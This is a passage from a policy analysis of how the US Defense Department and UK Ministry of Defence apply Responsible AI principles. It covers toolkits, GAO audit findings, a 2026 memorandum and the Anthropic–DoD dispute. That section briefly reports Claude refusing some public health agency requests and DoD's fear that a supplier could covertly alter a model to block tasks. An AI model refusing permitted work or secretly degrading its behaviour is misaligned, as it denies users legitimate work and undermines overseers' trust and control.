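| Tenet, 2021 | Tools, policies and guidance for the acquisition life cycle | The central AI office and the working council | Nothing directly |
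| Lines of effort, 2022 | Tools and processes for each stage of a system's life | The offices named in the Pathway | Nothing directly, except for weapons under Directive 3000.09 |
| Toolkit questions, 2023 | "What ensures data provenance?" and similar questions | The project team | Nothing; the Toolkit is voluntary |
| Contract and tests | The supplier hands over records and allows audits; testers log results for each version | The buyer, the supplier and the testers | The contract, if someone wrote the clause |

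The principle requires somebody to understand the software and be able to audit it, but does not specify who, or how well. The tenet and the lines of effort mainly require other offices to produce tools that might help the Army office.

The most important of those tools is the Responsible AI Toolkit, which CDAO announced on 14 November 2023. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023) presents it as a key deliverable of the Pathway. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for DoD, began testing the principles on prototype projects in March 2020, a month after DoD adopted them. It published guidelines in November 2021, according to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*. CDAO built on these guidelines and on civilian standards, and added a list of more than 70 software tools.

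The Toolkit is mainly a long set of questions, arranged by project stage. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* lists those on data for the team to ask: how the data was collected and labelled, whether it represents the conditions of use, and how changes to it are recorded. For the vehicle software, the answers might show that all the video came from deserts in summer, or that labellers had marked tractors as lorries. The team records the answers on a data card, a standard description of a dataset, and on a model card, which does the same for the trained model.

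CDAO then asks whether the team plans to use a traceability matrix, a table that links each version of a model to its test results. If the supplier updates the vehicle-detection software in March and it starts missing lorries in April, the matrix should show which version the testers approved and what they tested.

At this level, "auditable" has narrowed to a set of documents. Much of that is useful, because an auditor can check whether a data card exists but would have to define "appropriate understanding" before checking for it. CDAO tries to keep the broader idea by asking whether people with different jobs and technical knowledge can understand the cards. But this is one question among many, and a team could have excellent records that no commander has read.

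CDAO leaves several important choices to the project team. It marks some questions as "gates", which the team should deal with before starting the next stage. In some cases the team has to define the gate, including the performance threshold, because it knows the task best. But then people who want the project to continue also set the standard it has to meet. CDAO also asks the team when programme reviews will check the project against the principles, so the team chooses those dates too.

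The last step is the contract, and many of the earlier steps are of little use without the right terms in it. CDAO asks whether the buyer's requirements cover documentation, usage rights and access for auditing the model. It also asks whether buyer and supplier have budgeted for keeping the cards up to date and agreed who is responsible if the software fails in use. The Toolkit did not include standard contract language to cover these points, though CDAO's summary of it listed such language among the things it planned to add "in the near future". Until then, each office had to write its own or find someone else's. An office that left these terms out might later find that the supplier had no duty to reveal its training data.

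CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* describes itself as "currently a voluntary document and process", with no legal or policy authority of its own, so it never obliges the Army office to continue. It matters more when a binding rule gives projects a reason to use it. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons projects to show that they have plans to follow the principles and the Pathway, and a completed Toolkit could serve as evidence. But the directive does not cover software that only points out vehicles to an analyst, even if the analyst's report leads to a strike.

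### A binding instruction on public affairs

One part of DoD did put the principles into a formal instruction. DoD Instruction 5400.19, *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has been in force since 28 July 2025 and covers the use of AI by press officers and others who communicate on DoD's behalf. It cites the 2020 principles, the 2021 memorandum and the Pathway, and repeats the wording of the "responsible" principle. It then turns that principle into duties, most of them expressed with "will", and names the officials who must carry them out.

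Staff must identify the sources of an AI tool's training data and characteristics of that data, such as its completeness and bias. They must look for likely errors before they use the tool and have a plan for monitoring it afterwards. Before staff use generative AI to write something for the public, their organisation must decide who will check the output. Staff must record the AI's role in the file's metadata and be able to identify, on request, which elements it created. They must label realistic AI images as photo illustrations.

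These duties give people outside DoD some information about its use of AI, which the "traceable" principle does not. The public gets a notice when generative AI produced content central to a release, or when people would probably misunderstand it without one. DoD's reason is its own credibility. Openness helps the mission here because a statement that nobody believes is of little use, whereas in targeting DoD would usually expect openness to help the enemy.

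The instruction still leaves room for judgement. Staff give notice "when necessary to protect public trust", although a table of cases limits how they can interpret this. The duty to identify training data will be hard to meet with commercial language models, because their makers rarely publish full details. Staff must then consider whether a tool with better-known sources would be preferable, but they do not have to choose it.

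Even so, an inspector who found an unlabelled AI photograph on an official website could identify the broken rule, which the Toolkit would not allow if the vehicle software had no data card. Oddly, DoD's public rules are stricter about an AI-edited picture in a press release than about the records behind software that helps an analyst find a target. There may be classified rules for the analyst, and the picture is easier to regulate.

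### Named officers and risk levels in Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) wrote its procedure into a single internal rulebook, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The rulebook uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for good practice that staff are expected to follow as far as possible.

Traceability comes under the British principle of "understanding", and parts of it are compulsory. Staff must record the history of data, including suppliers' data, from its collection until the AI uses it. Every model intended for real use must come with enough information for people to understand the risks of using it, and this should include its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. The wording on contracts is softer, since buyers "should consider" access to data and algorithms. But a buyer who has to document where a supplier's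 data came from will struggle to do so without a clause that gives access to that information.

In ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and then to a test. MOD also acknowledges that this is often impossible with machine learning, because the system learns its behaviour from data and no particular line of code corresponds to "recognise a lorry". Staff must instead show that the training method and the data together achieve what the requirement intended. MOD accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision, and relies on testing to show how risky the system is overall.

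The rulebook also makes particular people responsible. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send the UK Ministry of Defence's second most senior civil servant an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. By October 2025, 17 organisations had nominated such an officer, including the army, the ministry's police force and the company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads. The ministry says these officers make sure that others build, test and certify systems properly, rather than doing that work themselves, and that serious problems reach senior people.

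A team must also give each use of AI one of five risk ratings, which determines who can approve it:

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A committee for the whole of defence |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |

This is an advance on a voluntary list of questions, because a team whose project has serious risks has to convince someone outside its own organisation. The weak point is that teams rate the risk that would remain if all their safeguards were in place and "working as intended". A team that is too optimistic about its safeguards will rate its project too low, and the senior officials who might have questioned that optimism may never see the project. MOD could reduce this problem by having teams also report the risk without safeguards,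 and sending projects with a large gap between the two ratings to a higher level.

The reporting rule is also slightly unclear, because project leaders must inform their Responsible AI Senior Officer about projects of "medium or high" risk, but those words do not appear on the five-point scale.

Like CDAO, MOD lets teams depart from requirements that do not suit their system, but British teams must assess and manage the extra risk. A cover note describes the rulebook as an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to plan how they will. Progress so far is limited. In its 2025 report, the ministry called its implementation of Responsible AI "formative" and said that over half of its organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training.

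Outsiders can read the rules but not the method for rating risk, which is in the second part of the publication. That part is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a discussion tool made with the ministry's science laboratory. Suppliers also have a ministry handbook on AI assurance, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects from them.

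### Can a checklist do the work of judgement?

There is a good case for toolkits, because most project teams include nobody trained in AI ethics and a shared list gives them questions they might not have thought of. Slides in *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), from the DoD information centre CSIAC, describe the aim as building "muscle memory" for new ways of assessing risk. A team has to consider whether AI achieves anything that a simpler tool could not, and an honest answer could end the project. CDAO also asks what protection whistleblowers have and, "if appropriate", how people harmed by a system can seek redress, a subject missing from DoD's five principles.

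Flexibility is another advantage, since software that schedules lorry repairs needs less scrutiny than software that finds targets. The records also help a new programme manager find out why a predecessor chose a dataset, and help an investigator see what the team knew before an accident.

The first DoD principle calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but a team can complete a form without exercising either. For example, a team may have to state whether its training data represents the conditions of use. One team watches hours of the training video, notices that none of it shows snow, and commissions footage that does. Another team is behind schedule and writes "yes" without checking. Both forms may end up with the same answer, and unless the form requires evidence, a later reader cannot tell which team checked.

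The Toolkit's design adds to this risk. Its filters show each team member only the questions for their own role, which saves time but may mean that nobody considers all the answers together. CDAO also advertises the records as a way to quickly demonstrate "due diligence" if a project comes under scrutiny, so that its owners can concentrate on the mission. A team that keeps records for that reason has little incentive to write down its doubts.

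How serious this objection is depends on the principle. Checklists work well in aviation partly because a co-pilot can see whether the flaps are down. Traceability can be checked in a similar way, by looking at whether a model card lists the known errors that testers found. But a ticked box labelled "judgement" would be nearly worthless as evidence that a commander used enough judgement before relying on the software. So a toolkit can probably do most of what is needed to make a system "traceable", a good deal to make it "reliable", and rather little to make its use "responsible".

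It also matters whether anyone independent reads the answers. A legal reviewer or a security official might use a completed Toolkit, but a project can export its answers to a file that nobody else opens. The British system has at least some designated readers, though their seniority depends on the rating a team gives itself.

The latest American version is shorter. In a conference presentation in September 2025, Johnson (2025), then DoD's chief of Responsible AI, described a "Rapid Deployment Toolkit" that displays only the most essential assessment questions and can filter them by role. Busy teams are more likely to finish a short list and answer it carefully, which makes the assessment more useful. The drawback is that someone in a central office now decides in advance which questions a hurried team can skip, although CDAO had argued for flexibility on the grounds that each project team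 knows its risks best.

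## Whether US defence projects followed the principles

DoD leaves much of the work on Responsible AI to its project teams, so its published procedures cannot show what those teams do. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a rare outside review of ten of their projects. GAO did so because the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked, in its report on the defence authorisation bill for 2025, for a review of how DoD implements and oversees its Responsible AI guidance.

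### The ten projects

GAO surveyed ten "components", DoD's word for its services, agencies and commands, about one selected AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the audit, lists them as DoD's five armed services (including the Marine Corps and the Space Force), two commands (Cyber Command and Special Operations Command) and three agencies: the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, officials answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025, and GAO's descriptions of the projects are current to March 2026.

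Several projects were close to the use of force. A picture caption in the NPR story *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) mentions weapons for recognising targets and defeating camouflage. Other projects process surveillance data or help with tactical decisions. GAO also mentions agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps on its own.

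The survey questions covered the six tenets from the 2021 memorandum, which concern DoD's organisation, not the five ethical principles. A team could have an oversight board and a monitoring plan and still field software that often mistakes civilians for soldiers. The answers therefore show how far these projects had adopted DoD's arrangements for applying the principles, but they are only indirect evidence of whether the systems were equitable, traceable or reliable.

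### What the officials answered

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Governance tenet | All ten had taken at least one step to apply it |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had established them in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to establish them in guidance |
| Project requirements | Four said they were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets |
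| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven said it would happen; three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |

Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But the governance figures mostly describe documents. Nine components had oversight bodies or plans for them, and only seven had started to set out in guidance what such bodies would do.

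The four answers about requirements are the most serious. In military procurement, a requirement is an official statement of what a system must do, and testers judge the system against it. If the requirements for a target-recognition program specify how many tanks it must find but don't require its training data to be traceable, the program can pass every test with no record of that data. DoD evidently knew this in 2021, because one of the six tenets calls for including Responsible AI in requirements. A weapons project would have less excuse than the others, because Directive 3000.09 has required weapons that use AI to comply with the ethical principles since 2023.

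Monitoring matters because software that worked well in testing can get worse in use. If an enemy repaints its vehicles, a program trained on the old pattern may start to miss them. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that Responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI" (quoted in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). On this view, the three officials who did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems had a military problem as well as an ethical one.

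Six offices said they had identified risks in using their systems in operations, as teams are supposed to do under the procedures. The four that had found none may have had safe projects, or may not have looked hard enough. Few military uses of AI are free of risk, so these four perhaps deserve more scrutiny than the six.

Two DoD components described obstacles that a project team could not easily remove. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The Air Force reported that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. DoD staff therefore lack the information that the "traceable" principle is supposed to give them, and ethics training cannot supply it.

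The four officials had not necessarily broken any rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that people who build AI at DoD understood the tenets to be important. But she said, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day", and contrasted it with a department instruction. DoD has signalled that its staff should implement the tenets, but a project manager who ignores one for lack of time is not disobeying a formal instruction, whereas a press officer who published an unlabelled AI photograph would be.

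### The council and the Responsible AI Division

The Responsible AI Working Council, which brings together officials from across DoD and was supposed to help the project teams, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a generative AI toolkit and government-wide work on risk management.

Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they ran into Responsible AI problems that the council could have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the Pathway, DoD's 2022 implementation plan. The Air Force was building its own governance system and struggled to learn what other components were doing, so it may have spent time on problems that another service had already solved.

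The council has no charter to set its responsibilities or how often it meets, so it could go most of a year without meeting and still not miss a required meeting. GAO warned that it could lapse again. The Department of Defense had already written in the Pathway that the council should formalise its role through a charter approved by CDAO. More than four years later, GAO recommended the same thing.

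CDAO's Responsible AI Division organises the council's meetings. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten posts for this work, including an AI ethicist, but CDAO had filled only three by February 2026, when DoD knew of 378 AI projects. The division does not have to examine every project, but three people cannot advise many teams, and officials in the survey said that better access to people who know the guidelines would help them use AI responsibly.

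CDAO told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff while it was restructuring after its move down a level in DoD. Its records for April 2026, nearly four years after the Pathway was issued in June 2022, listed 29 of the plan's 64 tasks as incomplete. The completed tasks include one of the earliest, in which components designated or hired officials to lead their work on Responsible AI.

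### What DoD agreed to do

GAO recommended that CDAO issue a charter for the council and address the division's workforce needs. DoD agreed to both recommendations by email. A GAO representative confirmed to NPR that DoD had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after publication. NPR asked DoD when it would act and received no reply.

Oddly, DoD agreed to address a staff shortage that its own officials did not expect to end soon. It may find another way to do so, such as borrowing people from the military services, which GAO's wording would allow. The charter should be much easier to complete, since it needs only a few pages and a signature.

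DoD's agreement is a weak guide to what it will do, judging by its earlier record. GAO's *DOD Should Improve Strategies, Inventory Process, and Collaboration Guidance* (2022) made seven recommendations. DoD accepted them all, and GAO has closed six as implemented. DoD wrote a new AI strategy in 2023, adopted common terms for AI and produced a roadmap for its inventory of AI projects. Another of the six was to plan how to bring users onto a shared platform for developing AI. DoD wrote a roadmap but later dropped the platform in favour of alternatives, which GAO accepted as meeting the recommendation's intent.

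The seventh was for DoD to define who is responsible for what when the services and other offices work together on AI. In September 2024 officials expected to publish a charter for CDAO the next month, followed by a directive on the components' roles. DoD published the charter in November, but had not issued the directive by August 2025, when it reorganised CDAO and ordered changes to the charter. Officials now estimate they will finish by April 2027, five years after they agreed to define these responsibilities.

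GAO's audit of DoD's AI workforce had a similar outcome. According to DefenseScoop, auditors found that DoD had written descriptions of AI jobs but had not assigned responsibility or set a timeline for the remaining steps needed to identify who does them. GAO can only recommend changes, so its October 2026 report asked Congress to consider legally requiring DoD to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May.

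### Earlier audits of the inventory and of purchasing

DoD cannot apply its principles to projects it does not know about. In 2022 GAO found that DoD's inventory of AI activities left out classified ones. The February 2026 count was 378, but CDAO officials told GAO that the true number was probably higher and that they were still collecting information. Unlike most federal agencies, DoD does not have to publish a list of its AI uses, so outsiders cannot check the count.

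GAO's *DOD Needs Department-Wide Guidance to Inform Acquisitions* (2023) found that DoD also had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, and no firm plan or timeline for writing any. GAO asked 13 companies what they considered when they bought AI, and compared their answers with what DoD told its buyers. The military services had no guidance either, though some offices had informal resources, several of which stressed the importance of rights to data. DoD and the three military departments agreed to write guidance, and at least the Air Force now has its guidebook.

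GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at DoD. None of the agencies systematically collected lessons from buying AI, because their policies did not require it. This matters for traceability because an Air Force office that persuaded a supplier to open its training records would have had no duty to write down how, and the next office would have had to work it out again. DoD agreed to change its policy.

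DoD's Office of Inspector General has also examined CDAO. It recommended publishing a plan with ways to measure progress on AI, and reviewing which existing guidance belonged in DoD's AI policy. DoD produced the plan and reported that it was revising the guidance.

### How much ten projects can show

GAO warns that its findings do not apply to DoD as a whole. Four of the ten projects had requirements that ignored the tenets, but this does not mean that 40% of DoD's AI projects ignore its principles. Even if GAO had drawn the ten projects at random, the true share across DoD could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. GAO did not choose them at random, so even that range understates the uncertainty.

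The answers also come from the officials building the systems, who have reasons to make their projects look good, so the audit probably understates the problems. But the three who answered "don't know" may not have been the right people to ask, and a colleague may have had a monitoring plan.

Czyz pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage, which is a good reason for not yet knowing who will monitor a system after deployment. It is a weaker reason for leaving the tenets out of the requirements, because teams normally write requirements before they build anything, although a research prototype may not have formal requirements yet.

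The survey closed in August 2025, as the council was starting to meet again and five months before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the official meaning of Responsible AI. Since then, project teams may have received more help or felt less pressure to follow the tenets.

A small, self-reported sample can still disprove a sweeping claim. DoD announced in 2020 that its AI capabilities "will" have certain qualities, but the four answers about requirements show that more than five years later some projects had not built its approach into their official requirements. This is better evidence than a ministry's account of itself. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2025 progress report covers the whole ministry, but the ministry wrote it, and its main figures count organisations that have introduced guidance or appointed an officer, which an organisation can do without changing any of its projects.

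GAO's survey cannot show whether the principles made any difference, because it has no comparison with projects that lacked them. DoD tested weapons and reviewed their legality long before it adopted the principles in 2020, so some of the oversight bodies might exist without them. A fair comparison would be hard to find inside DoD, since the principles have applied to the whole department from the start. Auditors could compare the ten projects with similar ones from before 2020, though older records may not cover the same questions. They could also survey the same ten teams again once the council has a charter and the division has more staff. If the teams that received more help then made more changes than the others, that would be some evidence that the support works.

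## How a change of leadership or a contract can change what a principle means

GAO's auditors used the term Responsible AI as DoD had used it since 2021. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the term a new meaning in one paragraph of a memorandum.

### The January 2026 memorandum

The Department of War's six-page AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 is mostly about speed. Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force, set up seven priority projects, and told CDAO to arrange with suppliers for military users to get the newest models within 30 days of public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its makers and users intend. He also wanted to eliminate "blockers", including those in testing and certification that delay experiments.

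The paragraph on Responsible AI is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It bars DoD from using models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and requires the models DoD uses to be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is the part of a supplier's terms that lists what customers may not do with a product. Hegseth gave CDAO 90 days to make tests of objectivity a main criterion for buying models. He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

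The 2020 principles also deal with bias, but they cover unintended bias, whereas Hegseth objected to bias that a developer adds on purpose. The two rules could conflict. For example, a supplier might find that its model rates female officers lower because old promotion boards did, and retrain it to correct this. An engineer following the "equitable" principle would approve. An official following the memorandum might call the correction ideological tuning, and the supplier would reply that it had made the ratings more accurate. Which view prevailed would depend on how CDAO's tests define objectivity.

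The demand about usage policies has no counterpart in the 2020 principles, because it concerns what suppliers may ask of DoD, while the principles describe what DoD expects of its own staff and systems. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the law is the only limit on the customer, and DoD's ethical principles are policy, not law. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that applies to force in general, with no special standard for autonomy. The limit also changes with the law. If Congress permitted a new kind of surveillance, DoD could use the supplier's software for it without negotiating again.

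There is a good practical argument for Hegseth's demand. Companies write usage policies mainly for the public, and a model that refuses to discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb disposal team. DoD would also struggle to plan an operation if each supplier had a different list of forbidden uses. These are reasons for suppliers to offer military usage policies, as some already did, but they do not by themselves show that suppliers should set no limits.

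### Whether the 2020 principles remain in force

Hegseth did not cancel or mention the five principles, and DoD does not appear to have withdrawn them since. Directive 3000.09 still requires weapons that use AI to follow them, and the 2025 instruction on public affairs still cites them. In October 2026 DoD accepted GAO's recommendations to strengthen the council and the office that help staff apply the principles. The principles are most likely still in force, but they have less influence than before.

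One reason is that Hegseth told CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with his memorandum. That includes the Pathway and the Toolkit, and CDAO could comply by deleting a few questions or by rewriting both. Another reason is that a team that has to field a new model within 30 days will have trouble testing it properly for each use, although it could still document its data. If the team cannot both test properly and meet the deadline, it will probably meet the deadline, because that order is more recent and comes from a more senior official.

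The Barrier Removal Board could also excuse the team, since the principles are not a statute. Under the memorandum, the board reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who has supervised CDAO since August 2025. The same official oversees both the people who write DoD's guidance on Responsible AI and the people who can waive it. Nobody outside that official's organisation has to agree to a waiver, although somebody senior has to weigh speed against caution, and an official who knows both sides may do it well.

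The Defense Innovation Board had recommended formal policy so that the principles would last. DoD mostly relied on memoranda instead, and one paragraph in a later memorandum was enough to change the meaning of Responsible AI. The principles are now most secure in the directive and the instruction, which are harder to change. But DoD should not necessarily make every principle hard to change. Voters elect a new government partly to replace the old one's policies, and a military under civilian control should not have rules that no successor can alter.

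### Control over suppliers

In most AI principles, control means a person's control over a machine. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 of June 2026, which rescinded President Biden's NSM-25, defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor and correct a system, but it also applies the idea to companies. It orders agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable or degrade an AI system on which personnel depend, or prevent its use. It also bars anyone from materially modifying such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

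Much of this is ordinary military prudence. If a headquarters loses its software during an operation, people may die, whether a foreign hacker or an unhappy supplier turned it off. The rule on modifications also helps with traceability. If a supplier could replace a model without notice, DoD would have test results for a version it no longer used.

The rule also applies to a supplier with a good reason to step in. If a company learns that its model often mistakes ambulances for military trucks, it can warn DoD and offer a corrected version, but it cannot switch the model off. DoD decides whether to keep using the model in the meantime. It is less clear whether a usage limit in a contract counts as the ability to "prevent use". Unlike a remote off switch, which obviously counts, a contractual ban leaves the software running, though the supplier could go to court or refuse to deliver the next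 version.

NSPM-11 makes commanders and heads of agencies accountable for meeting its requirements on civil liberties, privacy and free speech. A White House fact sheet describes the aim as clear accountability under the "Constitutional chain of command". Officers and officials therefore answer upwards, to the president and through him to voters. A supplier that suspected misuse would have no role in this chain. The memorandum creates no right enforceable in court, so a person harmed by an AI system would have to rely on some other law.

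NSPM-11 also requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agencies can end a contract for default, when a supplier has broken its terms, or for convenience, when the government no longer wants the work. An agency may make exceptions for up to a year, and its head must report each one to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The framework that accompanied NSM-25 required officials to report when they waived safeguards for people affected by AI, whereas NSPM-11 requires them to report when they keep a supplier whose conduct conflicts with government policy. The separate policy on AI governance may add other reporting requirements.

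*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes NSPM-11 and an executive order from the same week as a more "custodial stance" towards technology firms, after the administration had given them a fairly free hand. The president also wanted agencies to buy from several suppliers and blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", one of which had by then been in court with DoD for three months.

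### The dispute between Anthropic and DoD

The American company Anthropic makes the Claude models. The fullest public account of its dispute with DoD is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 CDAO awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for DoD was looser than its policy for ordinary customers and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what DoD asked Claude to do and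 had no technical way to stop it.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the platform through which DoD gives its staff commercial AI models. DoD asked Anthropic to remove every usage limit and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December to early March Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In January Amodei also argued publicly, in a long essay, for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies, and the press quoted Hegseth as saying that DoD would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

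Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account DoD did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, DoD would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. A supply chain risk designation can exclude a company from defence contracts. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

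On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave DoD and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal decision followed on 3 March, and DoD's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Yet on 4 March Michael was still emailing Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

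### What each side wanted

DoD's main argument, as Hegseth put it, was that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, when those decisions belonged to the president and the people who elected him. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company may decline the government's business but cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

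DoD also cited reasons for distrusting Anthropic. Michael said Anthropic's leaders at a December meeting had expected DoD to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had asked a DoD supplier about Claude's use in a military operation, and in 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency.

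The evidence for these complaints is mixed. Having to telephone a company during an operation would be a serious problem for a commander. But the remark concerned exceptions that Anthropic was offering to allow, and the judge found nothing else in the record to show that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. Amodei had told DoD that Anthropic had no objection to the operation in question. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

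Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency could lawfully collect many small pieces of information about a person and use software to combine them into a detailed record of that person's life. A promise to obey the law therefore did not satisfy Anthropic. Amodei accepted that DoD, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help DoD move to another supplier.

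On weapons, the two sides were closer than their language suggests. DoD's principles require AI to be reliable, and Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing and senior approval before DoD fields an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's claim was also about reliability, but the two disagreed about whether a model's maker or its military user should make the final judgement on when it is reliable enough. Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails, while DoD knows more about the battlefield and answers to elected officials for the result.

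Anthropic's limits were also vague, a fault critics find in DoD's word "appropriate". An officer cannot apply the terms "mass surveillance" and "lethal autonomous warfare" until they are defined. The second term, for example, might or might not cover software that shoots down incoming missiles with people aboard the launching ship. If the contract does not settle such cases in advance, the officer has to ask someone, and DoD did not want officers to have to ask Anthropic.

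### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because DoD had relied on two different statutes. Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing how DoD obtains vital technology during a war. It ruled for DoD by two votes to one on 25 September.

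| Question | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a 2010 provision on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No: DoD had no articulable basis for expecting sabotage | Yes: DoD had "ample support" for its conclusion |
| Did the government breach the Constitution? | Yes: it punished protected speech and gave Anthropic no fair hearing first | No |
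| Result | The designation and the wider ban were unlawful | DoD may exclude Claude from its systems |

The judges disagreed about how much evidence of danger the government needs. DoD first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or change it during an operation. The government dropped that claim after Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once DoD had installed it, and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Judge Lin replied that any software supplier could do this, and that DoD distinguished Anthropic from the others only by its distrust of the company. She thought the distrust came mainly from Anthropic's public criticism. She also found that Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, had written the risk assessment, although DoD's rules gave that task to the under secretary for intelligence.

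The majority in Washington gave more weight to the nature of the technology. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called a model like Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the ruling that DoD "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks DoD considered necessary (quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The fear has some basis. DoD tests each new version, but testers can miss a behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, and a company that thinks a use is wrong has a motive to prevent it.

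However, openly refusing a contract term is very different from secretly sabotaging a customer's software, and nothing in the record before Judge Lin showed Anthropic moving toward sabotage. The government's own conduct also makes the fear of sabotage look weaker. It had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, continued to negotiate after the designation, and by April was discussing how agencies might use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lawfare, a website on national security law, accepted that Claude raised real questions about a supplier's reliability, but doubted that the designation was the right response. DoD could have ended the contract instead. Judge Lin stressed that it was free to choose another supplier, and her ruling does not require it to use Claude.

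The appeals court's ruling lets DoD continue removing Claude and bar its contractors from using it in defence work. Judge Lin's ruling blocks the broader punishment, including the order that military suppliers have no dealings with Anthropic at all. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal against Judge Lin's ruling.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the other case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases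 since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

### What other suppliers accepted

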